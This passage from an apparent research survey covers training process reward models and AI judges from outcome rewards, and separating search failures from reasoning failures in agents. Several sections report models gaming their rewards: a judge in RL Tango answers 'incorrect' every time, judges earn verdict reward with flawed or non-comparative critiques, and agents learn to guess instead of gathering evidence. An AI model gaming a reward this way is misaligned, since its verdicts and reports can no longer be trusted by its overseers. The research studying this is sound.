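$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

and training raises it for right solutions and lowers it for wrong ones. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum over the steps, and each step's share serves as its score. Yuan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. A step that is twice as probable under the trained model as under the reference model scores 0.05 × ln 2 ≈ +0.035, and one that is half as probable scores −0.035.

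Yuan and colleagues proved that the running total after a step equals a kind of average of the final scores of the reference model's possible continuations, weighted towards the best results. ImplicitPRM gets this estimate without generating any continuations. But the final scores in the proof come from the trained model itself, and a step that lowers them is unpromising, not necessarily incorrect. They tested ImplicitPRM by having it choose among sampled solutions, which reveals little about how well it finds errors.

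*AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) locates errors by looking for sudden drops in a model's confidence. The model first learns to predict from each partial solution whether the final answer will be right. If its confidence falls by more than a set fraction after a step, the method marks that step and all later ones as incorrect. With a threshold of 50%, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 passes, while a fall from 0.76 to 0.30, or 61%, marks the first error. These labels then train a new model. In a test on arithmetic mistakes, where the two sides of an equation don't match, the method caught 90% of the affected solutions. Such mistakes are among the easiest to recognize because they are visible within a single line.

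### Results in mathematics

Fan and colleagues trained TIPS on 3,200 solutions to problems from the MATH training set and tested it on ProcessBench. They also retrained the two earlier methods on one of the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, first with the same 3,200 solutions and then with 197,000:

| Judge | Training labels | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
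| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | None | 52.1 | 59.4 | 60.3 |
| The same with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 89.5 | 80.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct version | None | 64.8 | 58.1 | 63.8 |
| The same with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 84.6 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| AutoPSV on the instruct version | 3,200 outcomes | 39.0 | 21.5 | 28.6 |
| AutoPSV on the instruct version | 197,000 outcomes | 63.6 | 34.8 | 45.3 |
| ImplicitPRM on the instruct version | 3,200 outcomes | 52.6 | 14.4 | 26.7 |
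| ImplicitPRM on the instruct version | 197,000 outcomes | 56.8 | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | Human step labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

TIPS raised the thinking version's score by 24.9 points and beat every other trained PRM in the comparison, including one with 72 billion parameters. The PRM trained on human labels was built on an older model, so this result doesn't show that outcome labels teach more than human step labels would on the same model. The comparisons with the untrained judges and the two earlier methods are stronger evidence, and they show that the way a model learns from outcomes matters far more than the number of outcomes.

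The gain on Omni-MATH is large even though the link between steps and outcomes is loosest there. This is consistent with the theoretical guarantee, which is only a minimum. The judge trained on MATH problems, where the link is tighter, and may have applied what it learned about checking steps to the harder Omni-MATH problems.

Fan and colleagues credit the written reasoning for the improvement. When they told the instruct version to output labels directly, its score before training was 47.5 instead of 63.8, and training added 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Its verdicts became 5.6 points less accurate, while those of the reasoning version improved by 17.6 points. The direct responses were also almost identical, with an entropy of 0.002 compared with 0.31 for responses with reasoning. GRPO can learn little from such similar responses, so written reasoning may help both by letting the model check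 steps and by making its attempts more varied. This experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Another possible explanation is that TIPS just makes the model better at mathematics, so that it solves the problems itself. Fan and colleagues tested this by training the same instruct model to solve problems, with a reward for right answers:

| Instruct version | AIME 2026 (solving) | HMMT February 2026 (solving) | ProcessBench (checking) |
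|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3 | 36.4 | 63.8 |
| Trained to solve | 55.8 | 33.3 | 62.8 |
| Trained with TIPS | 53.3 | 31.8 | 77.7 |

Training the model to solve problems did not make it better at checking steps, and TIPS improved its checking but not its solving. These results appear to conflict with *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025), which argues that models learn to check steps as a side effect of training on problem solving. Both experiments used the DAPO-Math-17K problem set, but *Is PRM Necessary?* started from a base model. The instruct model had already been trained further, so it may have had less to gain.

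A judge can locate an error correctly but explain it inaccurately. Two PhD-level annotators reviewed 60 solutions graded by the instruct version after TIPS. The model located the first error correctly in 47 cases, but its explanation was accurate in only 38 of those, or 63% of the total. Better checking also did little to help the judge choose among answers. With eight solutions per problem, the thinking version chose a right answer 72.8% of the time before TIPS and 73.3% after it, while a majority vote reached 67.8%.

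### When verdicts improve and the reasoning gets worse

With an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same training quickly improved verdicts, but the ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. In a version of the model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, verdicts and step checks improved together and then stabilized. Fan and colleagues suspect that the weaker model learned to recognize solutions that were probably wrong without identifying what was wrong with them. They suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter, which requires no step labels. This limited the decline in step checking in their experiments, but they haven't shown that it works elsewhere.

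An earlier method, *RL Tango* (2025), trains a solver and a judge in alternation and rewards the judge for right verdicts and proper formatting. The solver's first solutions were mostly wrong, so the judge quickly learned a cruder shortcut, which was to answer "incorrect" every time. To prevent this, the method gives more weight to whichever kind of solution is rarer. With 80 wrong solutions and 20 right ones, for example, each right one counts twice as much as each wrong one.

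The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for an instruct version of the same model without this training. The developers then tested the method on a task with exact step labels, joining the last letters of the words in a list. Rewarding verdicts also improved the judge's step labels on this task, but progress soon stopped if the solver stayed fixed, which suggests that a judge needs new kinds of mistakes to keep learning.

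Shortcuts are especially likely when the judge compares two responses and picks the better one. Guessing is right half the time, and surface features such as length or tone may predict the preferred response. In the formula, such features lower the difficulty of the verdict, so getting it right depends less on the reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 30% of right preference verdicts came with flawed critiques, even from strong models. These critiques either were wrong or dwelt on trivial points and missed the main flaw. On MATH problems, the paper found very few right answers with invalid reasoning. ProcessBench found a higher rate, 18.8%, but Wang, Wang and colleagues used solutions from newer models and had a language model check them.

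Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured what verdict-only training does to such a judge. Human experts had written down the specific reasons for their preferences, and the researchers counted how many of these reasons also appeared in the judge's response. They compared a reward for the verdict alone with one that multiplied the verdict's reward by a score for matching the human reasons:

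| | Before training | Verdict reward only | Verdict × reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons matched | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Reasons that praise one response without comparing it with the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The two judges earned almost the same verdict reward during training, so the decline did not show in their verdicts. Rewarding the reasons also helped on new comparisons. On JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge and logic questions, the larger of two judges was right 82.0% of the time when its reasons were also rewarded, against 75.7% with the verdict reward alone. However, this method needs human reasons for every training example, and collecting them takes much of the work that verdict-only training was meant to avoid.

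### Agents and the steps they never took

For agents, Fan and colleagues trained TIPS on 2,905 trajectories and tested it on AgentProcessBench. The measure is the share of trajectories in which the judge correctly identifies the first error or its absence:

| Judge | HotpotQA (multi-document questions) | GAIA (web research) | BFCL (tool use) | τ²-Bench (customer service) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
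| Qwen3-4B, instruct | +0.8 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +6.0 | 42.5% → 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking | +0.8 | +7.6 | +6.4 | +6.8 | 43.7% → 49.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | −3.2 | +17.2 | +1.6 | +2.4 | 41.5% → 46.0% |

The average gains of 2.5 to 5.4 points are much smaller than those in mathematics, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. Each task set has 250 trajectories, so a gain of 0.8 points is two trajectories.

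Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to a looser link between steps and outcomes. An agent can fail because it left out an action, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, without taking any step that looks wrong. The refund agent that answers "paid" without opening the payment ledger fails this way, and the action it left out has no label. Suppose 100 trajectories contain only reasonable steps and 40 of them end in a wrong verdict. The step labels are the same for all 100, so they leave 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether the verdict is wrong, almost as much as a coin toss. A judge could still learn from its rewards to check whether the agent opened the ledger, but that would improve its verdicts more than its step labels. A judge that can act to obtain evidence could open the ledger itself.

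This explanation is plausible, and Fan and colleagues report in AgentProcessBench that 64.3% of the steps in failed BFCL trajectories were correct. But the explanation doesn't predict which task sets improved. Only 25.5% of the steps in failed HotpotQA trajectories were correct, so failures there usually showed in the steps, yet HotpotQA had the weakest results of the four task sets. The judges already did best on HotpotQA before training, which may have left less room for improvement.

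Judges of agents' work can improve a good deal when trained directly on step labels. Fan and colleagues used GRPO to train a model on 800 of the labelled trajectories, rewarding it for matching the human step labels. Its accuracy on the steps of the other 200 trajectories rose from 55.3% to 74.6%. This measure counts every step and is more lenient than finding the first error, so the gain isn't directly comparable with that of TIPS. It still suggests that step labels contain information about agents' work that verdict rewards don't.

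### When can verdict rewards replace step labels?

Verdict rewards are a good substitute for step labels when the visible steps largely determine the result, the verdict is hard to guess from surface features, and the judge can already reason through the steps in writing. Math problems with known answers often meet these conditions. In preference judgments, the verdict is often easy to guess from surface features, and in investigations, the visible steps often don't determine the result.

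Before training, developers can label the steps in a small sample of trajectories to check how closely faulty steps match failed outcomes. If many trajectories fail without a faulty step, or succeed despite one, verdict rewards are a poor guide to which steps are faulty. Developers can later use the same sample to check whether the judge is getting worse at checking steps while its verdicts improve. Outcome labels can replace step labels for most of the training, but developers still need some step labels to know whether it worked.

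A few step labels can also go into the training itself. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine 20% of PRM800K with a larger set of outcome labels. For each step $t$, their model estimates the probability $\alpha_t$ that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability $\beta_t$ that it repairs a faulty one. The probability that the solution is valid after step $t$ is then

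$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t.$$

Suppose a solution has a 95% chance of being valid, and the next step has an 80% chance of breaking it and no chance of repairing it. The probability that the solution is valid falls to 19%. If the step after that has a 70% chance of repairing an error and a 5% chance of causing one, the probability rises to about 75%. Step labels train the estimates along the way. An outcome label trains the last estimate and, because each estimate is calculated from the one before, all the earlier ones too. The method allows for solutions that recover from a mistake, which many PRMs treat as lost after the first error. In reinforcement learning, it improved results by an average of 2.1% over a published PRM from the Qwen team. That comparison covers mathematics, where a faulty solution contains a step that broke it. When an agent fails because it never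 opened the right record, there may be no such step.

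## Why does a wrong verdict not show whether the search or the reasoning failed?

A right verdict usually requires both a successful search and sound reasoning, but an outcome reward depends only on whether the verdict is right. In the refund case, the agent can wrongly answer "paid" because it never opened the ledger or because it misread it. This ambiguity also affects what the agent learns, since it is rewarded for searching well only to the extent that it also reasons well, and vice versa.

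### Two agents with the same accuracy

Take 100 complaints like the one about the 60 euros, where the chat and the order page point to "paid" and only the ledger shows that the bank rejected the transfer. Three numbers describe how an agent handles them:

- $h$ is the chance that it finds the decisive evidence, here by opening the ledger.
- $u$ is the chance of a right verdict when it has found that evidence.
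- $g$ is the chance of a right verdict when it hasn't.

Its accuracy is then

$$P = hu + (1-h)g.$$

One agent searches thoroughly but reads badly, and another reads carefully but often stops too soon. For both, $g$ is only 0.2, because the other two records are misleading.

| | Thorough searcher | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| $h$, $u$, $g$ | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.92, 0.2 |
| Opened the ledger, right verdict | 54 | 46 |
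| Opened the ledger, wrong verdict | 36 | 4 |
| Never opened it, right verdict | 2 | 10 |
| Never opened it, wrong verdict | 8 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 56% | 56% |

The two agents need different repairs. Raising the thorough searcher's $u$ to 0.92 increases its accuracy to 85%, while perfect search would increase it only to 60%. For the careful reader, raising $h$ to 0.9 gives 85% accuracy, while perfect reading gives only 60%. A developer who sees only verdicts can't tell which repair an agent needs. More verdicts would improve the estimate of $P$ but still leave $h$, $u$ and $g$ undetermined.

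The trajectories do help, because we can count how often an agent opened the ledger. But the estimate of $u$ comes only from the complaints on which the agent chose to open it. If those were the easy ones, the estimate will overstate how well the agent reads the ledger.

Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, raise the same objection to measuring exploration by success rates, because an agent may explore thoroughly and still fail to use what it found. An agent can also fail because it explores poorly. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models had a limited number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden landscape. They often settled on a local peak early and spent most of their remaining queries near it. Simple hand-written search strategies consistently beat them.

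### What the reward teaches

The formula also shows how much reward an agent gains from a small improvement in each number:

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial h} = u-g, \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial u} = h, \qquad \frac{\partial P}{\partial g} = 1-h.$$

Finding evidence more often improves an agent's results only if the agent does better with the evidence than without it, and using evidence better helps only when the agent has found it. An agent that can't use evidence therefore gains nothing by seeking it, and one that never finds any can't learn to use it. This mutual dependence is the *exploration-reasoning coupling*.

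Here are the gains for the same two agents and for a beginner that is poor at both skills:

| Agent | $h$, $u$, $g$ | Accuracy | Gain from better search | Gain from better use | Gain from better guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough searcher | 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 | 56% | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Careful reader | 0.5, 0.92, 0.2 | 56% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Beginner | 0.05, 0.25, 0.2 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

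For the first two agents, the largest gain comes from improving the weaker skill, so an outcome reward pushes training in a useful direction without anyone diagnosing the fault. The beginner gets a much weaker signal. It opens the ledger in only one rollout out of 20, and doing so raises its chance of a right verdict by only 0.05. It would need about 1,600 rollouts before that difference equalled one standard error. For the careful reader, the difference is 0.72 and shows up within a few rollouts.

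The beginner can quickly learn to guess. If "not paid" is the right answer to most complaints of this kind, it can raise $g$ from 0.2 to 0.5 without opening anything, and its accuracy rises from 20% to 49%. But $u-g$ is now −0.25, so rollouts that open the ledger score worse on average than those that don't, and training discourages opening it. Liu and colleagues, in their work on search agents, call $u-g$ the grounding gap and also note that it can turn negative.

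### The chicken-and-egg problem

*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) described this trap before language-model agents were common. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent practises on many related problems so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. In each problem, the agent first gets an episode to explore and then has to perform the task (exploitation). The paper's example is a robot chef that works in a different kitchen each time. The robot has no reason to look for the ingredients until it can cook with them, but it can't learn to cook until it can find them.

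The usual method trains both skills from the final reward. Suppose the robot happens to look into every fridge and then ruins the meal. The low reward trains it to stop looking into fridges. It then explores even less often, so it has fewer chances to learn to cook, and its cooking stays bad too. This is likely at the start of training because both skills are poor then.

Their method, DREAM, breaks the circle with a *problem ID*, a unique label for each training problem, such as the number of the kitchen. It trains the two skills as follows:

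1. The exploitation policy receives an encoding $z$ of the problem ID, $\mu$, and learns the task without having to explore. In effect, it memorises where the ingredients are in kitchen 17.
2. A penalty removes from $z$ whatever the task doesn't require, such as the color of the walls.
3. The exploration policy earns reward for observations from which a third model, the *decoder*, can work out $z$.
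4. In a new kitchen, where the ID would mean nothing, the agent explores, the decoder infers $z$, and the exploitation policy uses it.

The first two parts maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(z;\mu)\big] - \lambda\, I(z;\mu),$$

where $V$ is the total reward from the task, $I$ is the amount of information that $z$ carries about the ID, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The exploration reward at step $t$ is

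$$r_t = \log q(z \mid \tau_{t+1}) - \log q(z \mid \tau_t) - c.$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the exploration up to step $t$, $q$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the true encoding, and $c$ is a small penalty per step. If the robot is equally likely to be in any of four kitchens and one look into the fridge reveals which, $q$ rises from 0.25 to 1 and the reward is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, minus $c$. A second look into the same fridge adds no information, so its reward is $-c$. The exploration reward doesn't depend on how well the robot cooks.

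The first part of the method sets $h$ to 1 in the refund formula during practice. The agent always has the ledger, so it gets the full benefit of every improvement in reading.

### How much the split can save

Liu and colleagues proved that separating the skills can save an exponential amount of practice. In their example, an agent takes $H$ actions in a row and has $|A|$ options each time, which gives $N = |A|^H$ possible sequences. Only one sequence reveals which problem the agent is in. There are also $N$ problems, and in each of them a different sequence earns the reward. With purely random practice, the expected number of trials before the learned exploration is guaranteed to be the best one is

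| Method | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| DREAM | At most on the order of $N \log N$ |
| Training both skills from the final reward | At least on the order of $N^3 \log N$ |

The ratio is $N^2$. With two options per action, this is 64 for sequences of three actions and about a million for sequences of ten. The learner that depends on the final reward must happen to try both the revealing sequence and the rewarded one in the same trial, and do so for every problem. DREAM's decoder can identify the revealing sequence from a single example, whether or not the agent later earns a reward.

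The guarantee is a demanding standard, and a learner may explore well long before meeting it. DREAM's own requirement still grows exponentially with the number of actions, because the agent has to find the revealing sequence by chance at least once. DREAM removes the added difficulty of having to succeed at both skills together, but the search itself remains difficult.

The experiments used small neural networks in simulated worlds:

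- In a grid world, the agent had to learn where four colored buses went. DREAM rode three of them, inferred the destination of the fourth, and ignored gray buses that were of no use. Two methods trained on the final reward did no better than an agent that didn't explore at all.
- In a cooking task, DREAM checked every fridge. The best competing method checked them only sometimes, and its returns were 3.8 times lower.
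- In a 3D room, a sign behind a barrier gave the color of the object to collect. A right object earned +1 and a wrong one −1. Only DREAM learned to read the sign. The methods trained on the final reward learned to stay away from all the objects, which earns about 0.

The last result is the clearest case of the trap. Picking up an object is risky without the sign, so the agent learns to avoid objects, and the sign is then no longer useful to it. But Liu and colleagues designed these tasks to require deliberate exploration and ran each method three times, so the results are better evidence that the trap exists than of how common it is.

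In *Giving Feedback on Interactive Student Programs with Meta-Exploration*, Liu, Stephan and colleagues (2022) trained a judge to play a student's ball-and-paddle game and then report which of eight possible programming errors it contained. The judge reached 84.8% accuracy when only the final grade rewarded its play, and 94.3% with a DREAM-style reward for informative moves. The F1 scores, which reflect how well a judge finds the errors that are really there, differed much more, at 36.6% and 84.6%. Part of the second judge's advantage came from learning a separate way of playing for each error, but a version with a single way of playing still reached 91.3% accuracy and an F1 score of 70.8%.

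Accuracy makes the first judge look better than it is because most errors are rare. In 12% of the training programs, for example, hitting the ball into the goal doesn't score a point. A judge that never tries this and always reports "no error" is right 88% of the time, so $g$ is 0.88 and perfect testing could raise accuracy by at most 0.12. A high rate of lucky verdicts hides a poor search and reduces the incentive to improve it.

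### The same trap in language models

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, found this pattern in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In MediQ, one of their tasks, the agent questions a simulated patient and then chooses a diagnosis. Training on the outcome raised the reward, but the agent's questions uncovered no more new facts per turn than before.

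To find out how much the patient's answers mattered, the researchers replaced every one of them with "Unknown":

| | Normal answers | Every answer "Unknown" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before outcome training | 41.3% | 30.5% | 10.8 points |
| After outcome training | 61.0% | 55.5% | 5.5 points |

The formula is equivalent to $P = g + h(u-g)$, so the last column roughly estimates $h(u-g)$, the part of the accuracy that comes from the evidence. This estimate fell by about half while accuracy rose by almost 20 points. The agent had mostly become better at diagnosing from the opening description, and it also kept its first diagnosis more often.

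A second test kept the agent's questions fixed but had a stronger reasoner, such as a frontier model, interpret the answers. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with higher reward than when the agent interpreted the answers itself. The agent's weak reasoning had kept its good questions from raising its reward.

Zou and colleagues also proved that learning is slow when both skills are weak. Let $I$ measure how informative the agent's actions are, judged by how much an ideal reasoner could learn from the results, and let $C$ measure how much progress towards the truth the agent's own beliefs make. Ignoring smaller terms, one training update changes them by at most

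$$\Delta I \le \eta\,\alpha\, C, \qquad \Delta C \le \eta\,(\beta_I I + \beta_C C),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update and the other Greek letters are positive constants. The first inequality has the same form as $\partial P/\partial h = u-g$, since the search can improve only as fast as the agent's present use of evidence allows. The theorem rests on several technical assumptions, and it limits the speed of escape without ruling escape out. One experimental result supports the coupling directly. When the researchers gave extra credit only to informative actions, the agents also became measurably better at using the answers.

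Outcome rewards don't always lead into the trap. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark in which agents trace data faults to their cause, measures the gap between right answers and answers the agent has backed with evidence. On faults caused by a renamed column, training with GRPO on correctness alone reduced this gap from 0.622 to 0.292. Adding an explicit reward for evidence reduced it further, but only to 0.208. *DataTrace* attributes the reduction from correctness alone to agents sampling their own attempts and coming to favor evidence-backed routes to right answers. The formula predicts this when $u$ is well above $g$ and the agent already finds the evidence fairly often. In *DataTrace*, however, learning from recorded attempts labelled only by outcome widened the gap.

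### Where one trajectory blurs the line

DREAM could separate the skills because exploration and exploitation took place in different episodes, but in an investigation they alternate. After the refund agent reads the order page, its next step depends on how it interprets the word "refunded". It opens the ledger if it reasons that a shop's own status page may not show a rejected transfer, and stops if it reasons that two agreeing records are enough.

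What the agent has found also changes what counts as good reasoning. An agent that has seen only the chat and the order page can fairly conclude that the refund went out, but the same conclusion is a mistake once it has opened the ledger.

How hard it is to separate search errors from reasoning errors depends on how the judge chooses its checks. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that carry out a prescribed set of checks, judges that plan their checks after seeing the task, and judges that revise the plan as results come in. When the checks are prescribed, the designer is responsible for a missing check and the judge for any misreading. But a judge that revises its plan can miss a record because it misread an earlier one.

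The decision to stop searching involves both search and reasoning, because it ends the search and implies an inference that the evidence is sufficient or that more searching won't help. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied this decision in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. They gave agents up to eight actions to answer a question and a search tool that the researchers could deliberately break, so that it returned paragraphs about something else.

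The models whose judgments the researchers recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions, and otherwise they mostly kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers made it answer, it was right on 114. It judged each result correctly and often knew the answer, but this didn't lead it to stop searching.

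Telling Qwen3-8B how many actions it had left gave an average success rate of 46.4%, and forcing it to answer after five useless results gave 47.4%, but these similar scores came from very different behavior. When the researchers doubled the number of actions, the small models that knew their budget answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to the broken tool and gained nothing. Under the forced rule, the models stopped at the same point as before.

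Other agents stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a finding from SeekBench, an earlier benchmark, that search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of trajectories. Searching too long and stopping too early may both happen because the decision to stop isn't based on the evidence gathered.

The formula for $P$ holds in all these cases, because an agent either found the decisive evidence or didn't. But $h$ depends on reasoning as well as searching skill. A careful reader that stops after the order page has a low $h$ because of what it inferred that page proves.

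### Sensible searches and successful searches

With step-by-step labels, the search and the reasoning could get separate scores, but a search can be sensible when the agent makes it and still find nothing. Suppose the shop keeps one ledger for domestic transfers and another for foreign ones, and 80% of refunds are domestic. An agent that doesn't know which kind of refund it is dealing with should open the domestic ledger first.

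| First search | Finds the transaction? | Label based on the result | Label based on what the agent knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic ledger | Yes, in 80% of cases | Good | Good |
| Domestic ledger | No, in 20% of cases | Bad | Good |
| Foreign ledger | Yes, in 20% of cases | Good | Bad |
| Foreign ledger | No, in 80% of cases | Bad | Bad |

Labeling a step by its result brings the outcome back into process supervision, so luck affects the step's score much as it affects a verdict's. Over many complaints the luck averages out, and the domestic ledger still scores higher. More labels don't fix two other problems. An empty search can be valuable, since a domestic ledger without the transaction shows that the refund must be in the foreign one. And a reward for finding something favors records that always contain something, such as the order page, over the record that would settle the complaint.

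An information reward like DREAM's handles the first problem because it also rewards ruling things out. But the reward still depends on the result in each case. Suppose the correct answer is "not paid" and the agent starts by giving it a probability of 0.5. The order page lowers this to 0.2, and the ledger then raises it to 0.98. Opening the order page earns $\ln(0.2/0.5) \approx -0.92$, and opening the ledger earns $\ln(0.98/0.2) \approx +1.59$. The order page was a reasonable place to look, and its status is probably accurate in most complaints, so opening it would earn a positive reward on average. Here the agent loses reward because the page happened to be wrong. The probabilities must also come from a model that can read a ledger. If that model overlooks reversals, the reward for opening the ledger disappears, and the quality of the search signal again depends on the quality of the reasoning.

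Labels based on what the agent knew are not affected by luck, but they are harder to produce, because the labeller has to estimate how promising each record looked at the time and disregard what it turned out to contain. The labels that Fan and colleagues used in AgentProcessBench are a compromise. An action that fails through bad luck, such as a page being down, gets a neutral label instead of a penalty. But if the page loads and advances the task, the same action earns +1, so a successful search still scores higher than an equally sensible one that failed.

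### Tighter coupling, looser link

The claim that interaction ties exploration and reasoning together means that the value of each skill depends on the other. This is compatible with Fan and colleagues' explanation for why TIPS gained less on agents than on mathematics, which was that interaction loosens the link between errors in the visible steps and the final result. Their explanation is about how well a list of steps labeled correct or incorrect predicts the verdict.

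An agent's reasoning depends on the evidence its search finds. If the agent never opens the ledger, its ability to read ledgers can't help it. It may then reach a wrong verdict even though no step in its trajectory looks wrong, so the result is only loosely linked to the steps.

The two refund agents show that the link can vary in strength while the formula stays the same. Suppose a labeller marks every misreading of the ledger as an error and finds no errors in any other run. At 56% accuracy, the initial uncertainty about whether a verdict is right is 0.99 bits.

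| | Thorough searcher | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a marked error, all with wrong verdicts | 36 | 4 |
| Runs without a marked error | 64 | 96 |
| Wrong verdicts among these | 8 | 40 |
| Uncertainty left once the labels are known | 0.35 bits | 0.94 bits |

Step labels explain most of the thorough searcher's failures but almost none of the careful reader's. Real trajectories fall between these two cases, and a step's label can differ from the run's outcome in either direction. In the customer-service tasks of AgentProcessBench, 47.3% of the steps in failed runs were correct, and 8.0% of the steps in successful runs were incorrect.

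A stricter labeller could mark "paid" as an unsupported conclusion whenever the agent hadn't checked the ledger. But the labeller would have to know that the ledger exists and can override the other records, and if the agent never opens the ledger, the trajectory may contain neither fact.

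## How can a failed investigation be traced to its cause?

Developers can't tell from a verdict alone whether an agent searched badly or reasoned badly, but they usually also have the trajectory and can often rerun the task with something changed. Every method below uses the trajectory, reruns, or both, and each requires an assumption about what the agent would have done with better evidence or better reasoning.

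### Comparing the agent with an ideal user of its evidence

Grams and colleagues had language models explore mazes and grids of rooms containing balls worth 1 to 10 points. An agent can collect up to three balls per episode and remembers its earlier episodes. After each episode, a program calculates the best return that anyone could earn using only what the agent has seen so far. The hypothetical player who earns it is the *exploitation oracle*. Let $R^*$ be the highest possible return, $R^{\sigma}$ the oracle's return and $R$ the agent's own. The lost reward, or regret, then splits into an exploration gap and an exploitation gap:

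$$\Delta^{\text{explore}} = R^* - R^{\sigma}, \qquad \Delta^{\text{exploit}} = R^{\sigma} - R, \qquad \text{Regret} = \Delta^{\text{explore}} + \Delta^{\text{exploit}}.$$

If even the oracle falls short of the maximum, the agent hasn't seen enough. If the agent falls short of the oracle, it didn't collect everything its knowledge allowed.

In the paper's worked example, the best possible return is 15. The agent first earns 9, the most it can earn with what it knows, so its regret of 6 is entirely exploration gap. In the next episode it tries an unfamiliar route and earns only 3, which doubles its regret to 12. But it learns enough from the route for the oracle to earn 12, so the exploration gap shrinks to 3 and the other 9 is exploitation gap. An exploitation gap is therefore not always a fault, because it includes reward that an agent gives up to learn something.

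The split separates models that look alike by total regret. These are results for the last episode in the grids of rooms, as shares of the highest possible return:

| Player | Regret | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| o1-mini | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Random moves | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet used what it had seen well but explored little better than a random walk, while o1-mini found nearly everything. The eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, and only three explored clearly better than random moves did.

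The same arithmetic applies to the two refund agents that were both right 56% of the time. Suppose an oracle is always right when it has the ledger and, like the agents, is right 20% of the time without it. With the thorough searcher's evidence, the oracle would be right 92% of the time, so the exploration gap is 8 points and the exploitation gap is 36. With the careful reader's evidence, it would be right 60% of the time, so the exploration gap is 40 points and the exploitation gap is 4.

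Such an oracle is rarely available, because somebody has to work out the best use of any evidence the agent might collect. A program can do this for a maze with known rewards, where it is a routing problem, but nobody can compute the best possible conclusion for a half-finished medical or legal investigation. Grams and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation is intractable in many environments, though designers who know an environment fully can sometimes define the oracle in advance. They also tried using Llama 3.3 70B as the oracle and got unreliable results. A current model might do better, but any evidence it misread would wrongly enlarge the agent's exploration gap.

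### Giving the agent the missing evidence

Developers can also give the agent the evidence it failed to find, without changing how it reasons. If the agent then succeeds, its search caused the failure.

*RoboQuest* (Liu, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) contains ten tasks in which a simulated kitchen robot has to find something out, such as which drawer holds an object, before it can finish. The best of five frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 23.2% of episodes. The three strongest models succeeded 72% to 81% of the time on eight component skills, such as opening a drawer or turning a cube, when they were given the information that the full task would have hidden.

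That contrast makes search look worse than it is. A full task chains many actions together, and if it needs six that each work 80% of the time, with no second tries, all six work only 26% of the time. It is more informative to keep the action the same and vary what the agent knows. In one task the robot must open unfamiliar containers, and in another it must slide a chain of bolts in the right order, with the bolts either visible or under a cover:

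| Model | Container, told how it opens | Container, must find out | Bolts visible | Bolts covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 70% | 94.4% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 45% | 94.4% | 36.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 78% | 72.2% | 60.1% |

Hiding the bolts hardly affected GPT-6 Astra but cut Claude Opus 5.5's successes by more than half. Even with the bolts hidden, poor search was only part of the problem. In 12 of 26 failed attempts, Opus pulled a blocked bolt three or more times without changing its plan, so it had the evidence but didn't learn from it.

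A rerun can also change more than the evidence. The models opened drawers and cabinets in only 30% to 60% of the isolated tests but in 75% to 90% of their attempts during full tasks, possibly because by then they were used to the robot's controls. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite effect. During long tasks in customer service and record keeping, agents failed at simple operations such as averaging a list of times, but the same model consistently got the average right when given only the list. During the task, the list had been mixed in with instructions and other tool outputs. A fairer test of the refund agent would therefore add the ledger to its existing trajectory at the point where it stopped, rather than start a new run with only the ledger.

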